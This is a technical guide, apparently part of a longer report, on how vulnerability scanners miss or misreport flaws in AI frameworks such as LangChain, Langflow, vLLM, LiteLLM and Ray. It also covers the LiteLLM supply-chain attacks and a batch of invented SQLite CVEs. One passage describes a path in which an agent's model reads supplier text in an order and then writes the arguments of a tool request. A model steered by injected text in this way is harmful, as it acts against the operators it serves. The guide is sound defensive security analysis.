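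Some fixes are incomplete, including vLLM's first fix for its embedding flaw and, arguably, LangChain's December fix. In May 2026, LangChain's maintainers published an advisory for CVE-2026-44843. OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) lists the affected versions as those before 0.3.85 and those from 1.0.0 up to, but not including, 1.3.3. The main problem was that some older functions could recreate too many kinds of LangChain object from untrusted data. The December advisory had already listed three of those functions among the vulnerable uses. The May release also closed a way around the escaping that the December fix had added.

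According to the record for CVE-2025-68664, a team that upgraded to `langchain-core` 1.2.5 in December had fixed that flaw, and the record is still correct about it. But from 8 May, the same version matched a record for a new flaw. The new flaw's description doesn't mention the old CVE ID, so someone following only that ID would not have learned about it. Teams should check the installed version against all current records each time, rather than saving "fixed in 1.2.5" as a permanent result.

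Publishers handle incomplete fixes differently. When the software company N-able had to patch its N-central product a second time, the remaining problem got its own number, CVE-2026-18577, and attackers have used both flaws. Langflow's developers fixed a file-reading flaw in 1.7.1 and strengthened the same code in 1.9.0, but CrowdSec still lists 1.7.1 as the fixed version. CVE-2026-33017 reached the same Python `exec()` call as an earlier Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-3248, through a different endpoint. Its finder, Aviral Srivastava, considers it a separate vulnerability. Separate records seem right, but an operator who had patched the earlier flaw was still exposed to much the same attack.

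### Which Langflow versions have CVE-2026-0770?

Sources disagree completely about which versions of Langflow are affected by another flaw, CVE-2026-0770. The flaw is in the part of Langflow that validates code, and it lets an attacker run code without logging in. CISA added it to the KEV catalogue on 21 July 2026, so operators need to know whether their version is affected.

The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-0770*, lists one affected version, 1.4.2, which is probably the version the finder tested. GCVE's *CVE-2026-0770* (2026) reproduces this record, including the default status of "unknown" for every other version. NVD's product list, copied in cve.yack.one's *CVE-2026-0770*, also has only 1.4.2, but the CPE name there cannot express "unknown". A scanner that uses NVD's list will treat 1.4.1 and 1.5.0 as safe, although nobody has claimed that they are.

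GitLab's *CVE-2026-0770* (2026) lists all versions up to 1.7.3 as affected and states that no solution is available. GitLab last updated the entry on 19 February, when 1.7.3 was probably the newest release. If so, the upper limit of 1.7.3 works like a `last_affected` value and isn't evidence that the next release had a fix.

*Langflow < 1.3.0*, a page on the vulnerability-testing site Pentest-Tools, puts the limit much lower, which can't be right if 1.4.2 is affected. The page links to a report by the security company Horizon3 about CVE-2025-3248, the older flaw in the same validation code, which Langflow's developers fixed in 1.3.0. The page's limit probably came from that report. The same site's *Langflow <=1.2.x* gives a similar limit for CVE-2026-0768, another flaw in that code.

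So 1.3.0 is the wrong fixed version, 1.4.2 is affected, and the best available affected range runs from the first release to at least 1.7.3. The start of the range hardly matters, because versions before 1.3.0 have the older flaw anyway.

No Langflow release is confirmed to fix the flaw. The project's own advisory or release notes would be the best place to check, but GitLab's references don't include a project advisory. They link to GitHub's general database, NVD, the Zero Day Initiative (which published the flaw), an exploit and the Langflow repository. Langflow had reached 1.11.5 by 25 August, and a release up to then may well have included a fix, but the higher version number doesn't prove it.

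Operators should still upgrade to 1.10.1 or later, because that release fixed CVE-2026-9198, another Langflow flaw in the KEV catalogue. To check whether the installed release still has CVE-2026-0770, someone has to compare its validation code with the code in 1.4.2 or test it safely.

### When a version can't be placed

Some components have no usable version to begin with. Language models, for example, often leave versions out of the requirements files they write, as Wang and colleagues found. The first step is then to look at the installed copy. If the version still can't be placed in a range, a team can use these rules in order:

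1. If a vendor or Linux distribution built the package, use its advisory and its revision numbers.
2. If the commit is known, check the repository's history for every fix commit in the record. If none is there, look for the patched code itself, because someone may have copied the fix under a new hash.
3. If only the approximate position is known, look at the ordinary releases on either side. If the maintainers' advisory gives both the same status, use that status.
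4. In every other case, treat the version as affected and record the reason as "version not placed".

The third rule covers a development build made between `langchain-core` 1.2.1 and 1.2.2, since both releases are vulnerable to CVE-2025-68664. It can't determine whether Langflow 1.9.0.dev8 is affected, because that build falls between a vulnerable release and a patched one. The build needs the commit check, which it would pass. A preview of `langchain-core` 1.0.0 falls between the patched 0.3.81 and the vulnerable 1.0.0, so without a commit to check, it counts as affected.

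The fourth rule will cause some false alarms. For most packages these are easy to resolve, because the team can install an ordinary release that the advisory lists as fixed. Langflow has no such release for CVE-2026-0770, so version 1.11.5 stays on the list as "version not placed". Until someone checks the code, the operator should keep that server off the public internet and limit who can reach it.

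## Measuring what scanners miss, and why

The LangChain and Langflow records show how a scanner can miss a flaw, but not how often this happens. Measuring that requires scanning software with known flaws and comparing the alerts with those flaws.

Recall is the share of the real flaws that the scanner reports, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

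TP (true positives) is the number of correct alerts. FN (false negatives) is the number of real flaws the scanner missed, and FP (false positives) is the number of alerts for flaws that the installed version doesn't have. A scanner that flagged every package for every flaw would have perfect recall but very low precision, so a test should report both.

### A test with eight known flaws

A team can try this with packages it already knows. Each version below goes into its own throwaway container, isolated from other systems because the software is vulnerable.

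| Installed version | Flaws the scanner should report | What the row tests |
|---|---|---|
| `vllm` 0.11.0 | CVE-2025-62164, GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj | two advisories for one bug |
| `vllm` 0.12.0 | GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj | an advisory without a CVE ID |
| `langchain-core` 0.3.80 (PyPI) | CVE-2025-68664, CVE-2026-44843 | the older release series |
| `langchain-core` 1.2.4 (PyPI) | CVE-2025-68664, CVE-2026-44843 | the newer release series |
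| `starlette` 1.0.0 | CVE-2026-48710 | a package that others bring in |
| `@langchain/core` 0.3.80 (npm) | none of these | confusion with the PyPI package |
| `vllm` 0.13.0 | none of these | a patched version |

There are eight correct alerts, counting a flaw once for each version that has it. Somebody should check this list by hand against the maintainers' advisories. Copying the answers from the scanner's own database would only test whether the scanner's alerts match that database.

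Suppose a scanner reads only records with CVE IDs and uses only the Python community's entry for CVE-2025-68664, whose range stops at 0.3.81. It misses the second vLLM advisory twice and the older LangChain flaw in version 1.2.4. If it also treats the npm package as the PyPI one, it raises two false alarms for `@langchain/core` 0.3.80. Its recall is then 5/8 (62.5 per cent) and its precision is 5/7 (about 71 per cent).

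A real scanner will also report flaws that aren't on the list, since vLLM 0.11.0 has other flaws and installs many dependencies. Those alerts may well be correct, so someone has to check them, or a random sample, before counting any as false. Eight flaws are too few to estimate a scanner's recall in general, but enough to show the team which data source or version range to fix.

### Expel's coverage scores

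In August 2026 the security company Expel published a study of how well commercial scanners cover AI software. Expel was tracking more than 1,250 CVEs from 50 vendors and examined ten products closely. For each product it chose the three flaws with the most evidence of exploitation, or six for Langflow. It then looked for published checks for those flaws from the scanner vendors Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7.

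Three flaws and three vendors make nine checks per product, so it's possible to work out the counts behind the percentages:

| Coverage | Checks found | Products | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 of 18 | Langflow | 82–100% |
| 100% | 9 of 9 | Ollama | 70–100% |
| 78% | 7 of 9 | LiteLLM, n8n | 45–94% |
| 44% | 4 of 9 | Claude, Gradio, LangChain, OpenClaw | 19–73% |
| 33% | 3 of 9 | Flowise | 12–65% |
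| 22% | 2 of 9 | Hugging Face | 6–55% |

The intervals, which Expel doesn't give, come from the Wilson formula, a standard way to put a range around a proportion from a small sample. For LangChain, with *p* = 4/9, *n* = 9 and *z* = 1.96, it gives

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) ≈ 0.46 ± 0.27,

or roughly 19 to 73 per cent. Even the intervals for Hugging Face and LiteLLM overlap. The formula also assumes that the nine checks are independent, and they aren't, because a flaw that makes the news is likely to get a check from all three vendors. The real uncertainty is probably larger.

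Expel searched the vendors' catalogues for identifiers and ran no scans. A catalogue entry doesn't show that the check works. Expel gives 1.3.0 as the fixed version for Langflow's CVE-2026-0770, although the official record lists 1.4.2 as affected. A scanner with that mistake would count as covering the flaw but miss a vulnerable server running 1.4.2.

Some of the checks that Expel counted as missing may exist. For Tenable, Expel counted only the AI family of checks in Tenable's Nessus scanner, though Tenable's web, cloud and container products also cover AI flaws. Qualys shows most of its identifiers only to customers.

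The choice of flaws probably has the opposite effect and makes coverage look better than it is. Expel reports 94 per cent coverage for the eleven AI-related flaws in the KEV catalogue, which fits 31 of 33 checks. Those eleven include all the Langflow and LiteLLM flaws in the study, but none of the 24 flaws chosen for the other eight products. The scores for those 24 add up to 37 of 72 checks, or 51 per cent. Expel thinks vendors hurry to write checks for flaws that get attention. If so, coverage of the hundreds of less prominent flaws could be lower still, but the study didn't measure it.

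The study's headline figure, that 4.2 per cent of AI CVEs have evidence of exploitation, is even less reliable. The ten products had 33 such flaws, which is 2.6 per cent of 1,250 but 4.3 per cent of the summary table's total of 770 CVEs for those products, so the headline figure probably refers to the 770. Nine of the products have exactly three such flaws each, the number Expel chose to list, so a fourth in LangChain would apparently not have changed the total. Expel also accepts demonstrations and high EPSS scores as evidence, so a flaw can count without any known attack.

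Some of the numbers disagree within the article:

| | Summary table | Product's own section |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain CVEs tracked | 82 | 55 |
| LiteLLM CVEs tracked | 35 | 8, with 40 "available" |
| LiteLLM coverage | 78% | 89% |
| n8n coverage | 78% | 66% |

The two LiteLLM scores differ by one check. If LiteLLM has eight of its nine checks (89 per cent), the average of the ten products exactly matches Expel's overall coverage of 60 per cent, so 89 per cent may be the correct score. The useful finding for an operator is that the three vendors' published catalogues have gaps, even for flaws with public exploits.

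### Five tools compared with OSV

Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with real tools in *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems*. They built a reference list of 1,000 entries, 250 each from PyPI, npm, Maven (Java) and NuGet (.NET). Each entry pairs a package version with a flaw that OSV lists as affecting it. They gave the same package versions to five tools on 28 March 2026 and ran each tool twice. They then rebuilt the list to make sure that OSV's data hadn't changed in the meantime.

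| Tool | Recall, all four registries | Recall, PyPI | Recall, npm | Overlap, PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy | 96% | 94% | 100% | 72% |
| GitHub Advisory Database | 95% | 86% | 100% | 40% |
| Dependency-Track | 91% | 69% | 100% | 66% |
| Snyk | 90% | 95% | 84% | 67% |
| Sonatype OSS Index | 61% | 78% | 32% | 53% |

The PyPI column is the most relevant one for a team that runs Python software. Dependency-Track has 91 per cent recall overall but missed 78 of the 250 PyPI entries. The npm column deserves less weight because a single package accounts for 200 of its 250 entries. The paper's averages imply that the whole test covered only 83 packages, in 430 versions. The examples the paper names, such as `requests`, `keras` and `vite`, are established libraries, so the results may not apply to recently renamed agent frameworks.

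"Overlap" is the share of a tool's alerts that appear on the reference list. The formula is the same as for precision, but the researchers avoid that word because a real flaw can be missing from the list. They capped the number of entries, so the list omits some flaws that are in OSV.

In their own rerun 13 days later, a newly published flaw displaced an older one from the capped list for 20 versions of `vite`. Dependency-Track, Snyk and Trivy each gained 20 "false positives" on npm, almost certainly because they still reported the older flaw, which those versions still had. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that a tool raises false alarms.

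Recall also changed in the rerun. Trivy missed ten Maven entries in March and none in April, although the Maven part of the list was the same. Recall figures should always include the test date.

A more basic problem is that the test takes its right answers from OSV, so OSV itself scores 100 per cent by construction. Any tool that takes its data from OSV, or from the databases that OSV collects, will repeat OSV's mistakes and get credit for them. For example, OSV lists the Microsoft Teams token leak only under `openclaw`. If the test had included the old package, `clawdbot`, a tool that correctly warned its users about the leak would have been given a false positive, while a tool that raised no alert would not have been penalised.

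Mandl and colleagues consider this bias limited because, they argue, only Dependency-Track could have used OSV directly, and they had switched that source off. But their own overview of tools lists OSV among Trivy's data sources. GitHub's advisories make up part of OSV, and Dependency-Track was using them too. So three of the five tools shared data with the answer key, including Trivy, which ranked first.

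This affects the successes more than the failures. A tool may score high only because it copies from the same sources as OSV. A miss is better evidence of a gap, because OSV listed the flaw and the tool didn't report it even when given the exact package name and version. Some misses on PyPI could be exceptions, since 47 of the 250 entries there had no CVE ID, which may put CVE-based tools at a disadvantage.

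To measure recall independently, researchers would have to check a sample of flaws in the code itself, including some that OSV lacks. This is slow, which is why people use databases as answer keys. A team can still do it for the few packages it depends on most.

### Copied code: ShadowMQ

More accurate names and version ranges would improve a scanner's results on tests like these, but they wouldn't help it find vulnerable code that developers have copied into another project, because that project has its own name and version numbers.

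Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes a vulnerability that spread through several serving libraries. It began with ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs. Its Python function `recv_pyobj()` loads each message it receives with pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle can include instructions to run code. Meta's Llama Stack accepted these messages over the network without checking who sent them, so an attacker who could reach the port could run code on the server.

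Oligo reported the flaw to Meta in 2024 and then found nearly the same code elsewhere. A vulnerable file in SGLang even began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". When Oligo published its findings in November 2025, the projects stood as follows:

| Project | CVE ID | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | replaced pickle with JSON in 0.0.41 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | made a newer engine the default |
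| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | added message authentication in 0.18.2 |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | replaced pickle with msgpack |
| SGLang | none | incomplete |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | none | none |

The fixed version numbers come from DigiconAsia, which adds that vLLM's older engine was still vulnerable. An operator who had switched back to that engine could therefore have the flaw in a release that looked fixed.

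The CVE list and NVD had separate records for the first four projects but none for SGLang or Sarathi-Serve. A scanner could match `vllm` correctly and still report nothing for SGLang, because the `vllm` record does not cover SGLang. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) named SGLang among the affected projects, so at that point readers of the trade press could learn of a problem that scanners did not report.

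An SBOM usually omits the copy too. Dietrich and colleagues (2024), cited by Mandl and colleagues, found that scanners for Java packages also miss such copies.

The team has to search the code to find copies. For ShadowMQ, it can search the installed packages for `recv_pyobj` and `pickle.loads`. A match isn't necessarily a vulnerability, because many programs use pickle only for their own files, so the next step is to check whether the program accepts pickled messages from other machines. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, though it could identify only some of them as AI servers. Oligo sells a product that detects this behaviour in running programs, so it has a commercial interest in showing the limits of ordinary scanners, but the copied code and the missing CVE IDs are easy to confirm without it.

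### A malicious release: LiteLLM

LiteLLM gives programs a single interface to more than 100 model providers, so an installation often holds the passwords and keys for many other services. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. The code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy module. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file that ran whenever Python started, even if the program being run didn't use LiteLLM. Both versions searched the machine for keys and passwords and sent them to the attackers.

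The danger began with LiteLLM 1.82.7 and did not affect 1.82.6, so there was no older flaw for a researcher to report or a scanner to find. LiteLLM's *Security Update* dates the exposure from 10:39 UTC, and LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The earliest database entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), appeared at 16:15 UTC, when the packages were already gone.

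Following the project's own page didn't work well that day, though it is normally a good way to hear about flaws early. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that a researcher posted a warning on GitHub at 11:48 UTC, and that the attackers, who controlled a maintainer's account, closed it an hour later. Stolen accounts then buried the warning in messages such as "Thanks, that helped!", which made up 293 of its 334 comments.

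**The link to Trivy.** Five days earlier, attackers had compromised Trivy, the scanner that later came first in the ground-truth test. NVD's *CVE-2026-33634* records that they published a malicious version, 0.69.4, on 19 March. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action`, which runs Trivy in automated builds, to code that stole credentials. (Mandl and colleagues used 0.69.1.)

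LiteLLM attributes its own compromise to Trivy, which its build system ran. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the build installed Trivy without fixing the version, and the compromised `trivy-action` stole LiteLLM's PyPI token. Boost Security checked the build logs and found that the installer had fetched the clean version, 0.69.3, in every run it sampled between 19 and 24 March. It also found no use of `trivy-action` in LiteLLM's GitHub workflows. The route Snyk describes therefore looks wrong, but Boost still considers Trivy the most likely source, perhaps through a copy that a developer downloaded directly.

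The databases treat the connection differently:

| Source | Entry | Coverage of LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE list | CVE-2026-33634 | title and description concern only Trivy |
| NVD | CVE-2026-33634 | product list includes both LiteLLM versions |
| KEV | CVE-2026-33634 | product given as Trivy |
| GitHub and GitLab | GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76 | both versions |
| Python advisory database | PYSEC-2026-2 | both versions |
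| OpenSSF malicious packages | MAL-2026-2144 | both versions |
| Snyk | its own entry | both versions, no CVE ID |

GitHub published the CVE record, MITRE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), the evening before the LiteLLM attack. NVD later added the two LiteLLM versions to its product list. A scanner that uses NVD's product names can therefore flag LiteLLM, but the alert will describe Trivy, so whoever opens it could easily dismiss it as a mistake. The KEV entry, which CIRCL's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) reproduces, also describes Trivy without naming LiteLLM, though another feed on that page does name it.

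Expel's study had this problem too. It lists CVE-2026-33634 as one of LiteLLM's three most important flaws, but the safe versions it gives are all for Trivy. A scanner vendor could have received credit for covering LiteLLM with a check that looks only for Trivy.

The package databases are clearer. OSV's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026), GitLab's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) and Snyk's *Embedded Malicious Code Affecting litellm package* all concern the PyPI package `litellm`. A search of OSV finds the GitHub, Python and OpenSSF entries. Announcements were less complete. Schaumann's mailing-list notice, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026), has only one of the two versions in its subject line, though it links to the full advisories.

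On 21 October attackers compromised LiteLLM again. This time the project's own release system "built, signed and published" the malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026), so a valid signature was no protection. Reading the source code on GitHub wouldn't have helped either, because the malicious files weren't in it.

The package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Docker images tagged `latest` and `main-stable` contained it for slightly longer, so operators who used those tags need the image digest to tell whether they ran it.

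OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026) now includes 1.107.0, but that version was imported on 29 October, eight days after the attack. The entry's main text describes the credential stealer in detail, but a section from Amazon's Inspector scanner reports no malicious behaviour in the same version. The March advisories from GitHub and the Python community end at 1.82.8, so a scanner that relied on those two entries would miss the October release.

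Even with a complete and immediate record, scanners can miss past installations because they normally check only what is installed now. If the help-desk team had installed 1.82.8 in the morning and upgraded that afternoon, the evening scan would have found nothing, although the attackers would already have had the team's keys. Help Net Security reports that the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive from the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains. To detect a past installation, the team has to search its old SBOMs, installation logs and image digests for the malicious versions. If it finds one, it needs to replace every key that the machine could reach.

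Waiting a few days before installing new releases would have avoided both attacks, but it would have delayed security fixes. A lockfile with package hashes also helps because it keeps a new release out until somebody approves it.

The scanner test should also include malicious releases, but nobody should install one for the test. The team can add `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.8` and `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.107.0` to a test SBOM by hand and check whether the scanner reports them.

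## Checking whether a match is real and needs action

A scanner can match the right package and version and still raise an alert that needs no action. The flaw may not exist, or the help-desk system may never run the code that contains it. A team can sort its alerts with five questions, in this order:

1. Is the record genuine?
2. Is the vulnerable code present, and can an attacker's input reach it?
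3. Does the configuration expose it?
4. Are attackers exploiting it?
5. Does upgrading undo the harm?

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because nobody has to trace the code for an invented flaw. But if attackers are already exploiting a real flaw and the server is open to the internet, the team should cut off access first and answer the questions afterwards.

### The invented SQLite flaws

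In late July 2026 MITRE published a batch of CVE records, many of them for SQLite, a small database that most Python installations include. The records cited advisories in a new GitHub repository. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, a report for the security company JFrog, Berger (2026) tested six of them by comparing each advisory with SQLite's source code, compiling the official releases and running the supplied attacks with a tool that detects memory errors. None of the attacks caused a crash.

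The advisories didn't match the code either. One attributed the bug to a function that SQLite's developers added in 2025, long after the release in question. Another placed the bug at lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with only 2,706 lines. A third listed 3.51.3 as the version with the fix, but the affected file is identical in 3.51.2.

JFrog then audited 55 advisories from the same GitHub account and judged that 54 were invented and one contained a real bug with unverified details. Berger describes the tests for only six, so accepting the total of 54 largely requires trusting JFrog, but others reached similar conclusions. SQLite's lead developer, Hipp (2026), wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that a random sample had not included a valid one. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51300* reports a separate analysis that found the flaw didn't affect Red Hat's products. JFrog also used a detector that classed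 the advisories as AI-generated, but this is weaker evidence because people also use language models to describe real bugs.

The records reached NVD without anyone reproducing a bug. MITRE accepts reports through a public form that doesn't verify the sender's identity. According to Hipp, MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers. It published the records, NVD copied them, and other organisations added scores. Red Hat at first scored one invented flaw 10.0, the maximum, then lowered it to 7.6. In *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026), an Oracle engineer explains that most CNAs that assign CVE IDs to flaws in other people's code work on an honour system, because they often lack the money or equipment to repeat a test.

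Berger partly blames NIST, which in 2024 stopped analyzing every record in detail. That probably made things worse, but NVD's analysts work from public information, so a more consistent fake could have got past them before then too.

MITRE withdrew the records on 31 July. Coopersmith understood that it had rejected the whole batch, which may include the one real bug.

Nair (2026), in *CVE-2026-51296 sqlite*, opened a ticket for one of the flaws on the morning of 28 July, and Fedora maintainer Petr Khartskhaev closed it less than five hours later. Khartskhaev found that SQLite 3.41 didn't contain the code described in the report, so he checked later versions in case the reporter had given the wrong number. Later versions did contain the code, but the function returned immediately after freeing the memory, so it couldn't use that memory again. The supplied attack didn't work, and SQLite's developers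 hadn't acknowledged the report.

Berger lists four warning signs: no mention by the project's maintainers, no link to a code change, contradictory product or version data, and references to code that doesn't exist. Genuine records can have the first three. For example, NVD's entry for the vLLM embedding flaw had no product list for about two weeks. Missing code is much stronger evidence, if someone also checks the neighbouring versions, as Khartskhaev did. A team that lets an AI agent fix reported flaws should check for the code in this way before the agent starts, or the agent may try to patch a function that doesn't exist.

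### Tracing the code, and VEX

If the flaw is genuine, the next step is to look for the vulnerable code in the installed copy. The advisory or the fix usually names the function or file. This check also shows whether a fix has been backported.

Someone then has to work out whether an attacker's input can reach that code. For the Starlette flaw, this means searching the application and its add-ons for login checks that use `request.url`.

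In an agent, the path can pass through the model. The purchasing server in the help-desk system may accept requests only from LangChain, but the model writes the arguments in those requests, and it may have read an order containing text from an outside supplier. GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf describes such a path. Tools that trace function calls generally can't follow text through a model, so a result of "unreachable" is weak evidence when an agent can call the code.

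Sometimes a supplier has already checked whether a flaw affects its product and published the result in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement. Each statement gives the status of one flaw in one product: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. For "not affected", the supplier should give a reason, such as that the product omits the vulnerable code or that an attacker can't control its input. A team can also write VEX statements for its own systems, and some scanners, including Trivy, can read them and hide alerts for flaws marked "not affected".

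VEX statements can be out of date. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51297 (GCVE-0-2026-51297)* (2026) reproduces two VEX statements about one of the invented SQLite flaws. SUSE's statement, dated the day after MITRE withdrew the record, still rated the flaw "important". Red Hat's statement, from 4 August, listed 107 products as not affected and four as fixed, even though there was no flaw to fix. A statement also applies only to the product as the supplier shipped it, so a customer who turns on another feature has to check again.

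Suppliers mostly publish VEX statements on their own sites, which many customers and scanners never check. In 2026 the CVE Program tried adding similar information to CVE records. The program's *Supplier ADP (SADP) Pilot* explains how suppliers can act as Authorized Data Publishers (ADPs). A supplier whose product contains someone else's vulnerable component can add a separate block to that component's CVE record, giving the status of its own products. These blocks have the type `supplier`, so scanners can tell them apart from the original entry. The pilot's live phase ran from 1 April to 31 July, and participants included Microsoft, Red Hat, Oracle, Siemens and Cisco.

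Siemens' *Increasing Vulnerability Transparency with Supplier-ADP* gives the example of CVE-2025-2884, a flaw in code for security chips that several Siemens products contain. Customers who follow only the CVE list can now learn that those products are affected. Siemens began by listing affected products, which should help scanners find more real flaws. It expects fewer false alarms only later, when it also lists products that are not affected.

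The pilot's organisers wanted to know whether scanner makers would use the data, but hadn't decided how to measure success. They planned to review the results from August. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 19 August record no decision. The pilot has also done little so far for most agent frameworks, whose developers aren't on its list of participants, though the list is incomplete. Suppliers aren't allowed to use the blocks to deny that a flaw is a vulnerability. They have to use the CVE Program's dispute process instead, as happened with Ray.

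### Ray and the "disputed" label

Anyscale's Ray spreads AI work over many machines, and vLLM can use it to run models too large for one machine. Ray's Jobs API runs programs sent to it over the network. In August 2023, researchers at Bishop Fox found that it did so without requiring a login, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*. Anyone who could reach the API could therefore run code on the cluster.

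TechTarget reports that Anyscale fixed four other Ray flaws but called this one a feature. The Jobs API exists to run submitted code, and Anyscale expected operators to keep the whole cluster on a trusted network. According to a Plushcap summary of the company's statement, Anyscale planned to offer authentication later as an extra layer of defence. This design is reasonable for a closed network, but an operator who opens the wrong port has no other protection.

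Many operators did leave Ray open. Wiz dates the first attacks to September 2023, two months before the CVE record appeared. Oligo Security later described a wide campaign against Ray servers, which it called ShadowRay. Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* also describes a botnet that spread itself between clusters, and counts more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers. That figure covers all the servers attackers could reach, whether or not they broke in.

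The record stayed in the databases with a severity score of 9.8 and the label "disputed". NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) shows the label at the top of the page, and OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) stores it as `isDisputed: true`. Scanners can show alerts for disputed records, lower their priority or hide them, so a team needs to check what its own scanner does.

The version list may well have hidden more servers than the label did. The OSV entry and the CPE names in INCIBE's *CVE-2023-48022* cover only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, although Ray had no built-in login for the Jobs API until 2.52.0. SentinelOne's *CVE-2023-48022* extends the range to everything before 2.52.0. Neither range gives the right answer for every server that an attacker can reach:

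| Ray version and setting | Two-version list | SentinelOne's range | Can an attacker without a token run code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8.0 | affected | affected | yes |
| 2.40.0 | no match | affected | yes |
| 2.52.0, tokens off | no match | no match | yes |
| 2.52.0, tokens on | no match | no match | no |

The case in the third row has a second record. Ray 2.52.0 introduced token authentication but left it off by default, and in November 2025 VulnCheck published CVE-2025-34351 for that default setting. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) shows that VulnCheck withdrew it six days later at MITRE's request. The stated reasons were that the setting wasn't a valid vulnerability under Anyscale's security model and that the record conflicted with the 2023 one. NVD omits rejected records from its search results by default.

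The 2023 record was still active and disputed in October 2026. The danger depends on who can reach the Jobs API and whether it requires a token, so an operator doesn't have to settle the dispute. The operator can test access to the API by trying to connect from another machine. GitLab's advisory also links to a tool that Anyscale published for checking clusters.

### Which flaws to fix first

A team with more real flaws than time can rank them by severity (CVSS), by the estimated chance of an attack (EPSS) or by known attacks (the KEV catalogue). The three can give very different answers:

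| Flaw | CVSS | Evidence of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51297, SQLite (invented) | 8.8 | EPSS 0.34% |
| CVE-2025-62164, vLLM | 8.8 | EPSS just under 1% |
| CVE-2026-34197, Apache ActiveMQ | 8.8 | EPSS 62.52% |
| CVE-2026-45498, Microsoft Defender | 4.0 | in KEV since 20 May 2026 |

The ActiveMQ figures come from Black Kite and the Defender figures from SANS. A company that fixed flaws in order of severity would fix the Defender flaw last, after a reported flaw that doesn't exist.

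Severity scores may also be wrong. Sonatype found that fewer than one in five of the NVD scores it reviewed were correct and 62 per cent were too high, according to BetaNews' *CVE system struggling to keep pace with modern development*. Sonatype sells its own vulnerability data, and people can reasonably disagree about a score, as the vLLM example showed. But the result is another reason not to set deadlines by severity alone.

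A KEV listing is the strongest of the three grounds for acting quickly. The lack of one is much weaker evidence that a flaw can wait, since CISA adds a flaw only after attacks become known. Attackers began using Langflow's CVE-2026-33017 within 20 hours of the advisory, so even a prompt listing would have been too late for some operators. KEV and EPSS also cover only flaws with a CVE ID, which leaves out many of OpenClaw's advisories.

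VulnCheck's canary network, a set of servers that record attacks, provides better evidence of exploitation than Expel's estimate that 4.2 per cent of AI CVEs show signs of it. Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* reports that VulnCheck saw attackers use 694 CVEs from January to November 2026, 127 of them at least once to look for passwords, keys or tokens. Requests seeking these credentials rose from about 1 per cent of recorded exploitation in January to between 25 and 35 per cent in September and October.

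Open-source software, AI products and developer tools together accounted for 77 of the 127 flaws. The figures don't count AI products separately, but they do cover AI keys, which attackers have sought every month since May. VulnCheck counted 1,756 attempts to get these keys, from 406 internet addresses and through 27 flaws. OpenAI keys were the most common target, with 1,085 attempts, followed by Anthropic keys with 778 (one attempt can seek several kinds of key). By comparison, 4,784 addresses sought secrets from the web framework Laravel, far more than the 406 that sought AI keys.

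Attackers are looking for AI keys sooner after they start exploiting a flaw. They exploited older Langflow flaws for months before looking for keys, but they started within a week for newer flaws in Langflow and AutoAgent, another agent framework.

Medium-severity flaws made up 6 per cent of the 127 flaws but accounted for 23 per cent of the requests for credentials. Many such flaws score lower because they only let an attacker read a file, but that file may contain a cloud password. The numbers count attempts on VulnCheck's servers, and one flaw in the web framework Next.js accounted for 68,000 of October's 99,000 requests, so they don't show how often attackers stole credentials from AI servers. Still, they support giving a file-reading flaw higher priority if the server holds keys.

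A sensible order is therefore:

1. flaws in KEV, or with other good evidence of attacks, on any system an attacker can reach
2. flaws that need no login, on servers that are open to the internet or hold keys
3. flaws with a high or quickly rising EPSS estimate
4. everything else, by severity

CISA's Vulnrichment project adds some of this information to CVE records. It uses a method called SSVC, which, according to SecurityWeek, accounts for exploitation, safety impact and how widely people use the product. The entries also show whether an attacker could automate the attack, which matters for servers on the open internet.

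### What upgrading Ruflo leaves behind

An upgrade replaces vulnerable code, but it doesn't undo what an attacker has already done. Ruflo's CVE-2026-59726, for example, let anyone on the network run commands. Researchers at Noma Security disclosed it on 30 June 2026, and within 24 hours Ruflo's developers released a fix that also locked down the default settings. According to SC Media, an attacker could have taken the API keys for model providers, read users' conversations and altered the agents' memory before the fix.

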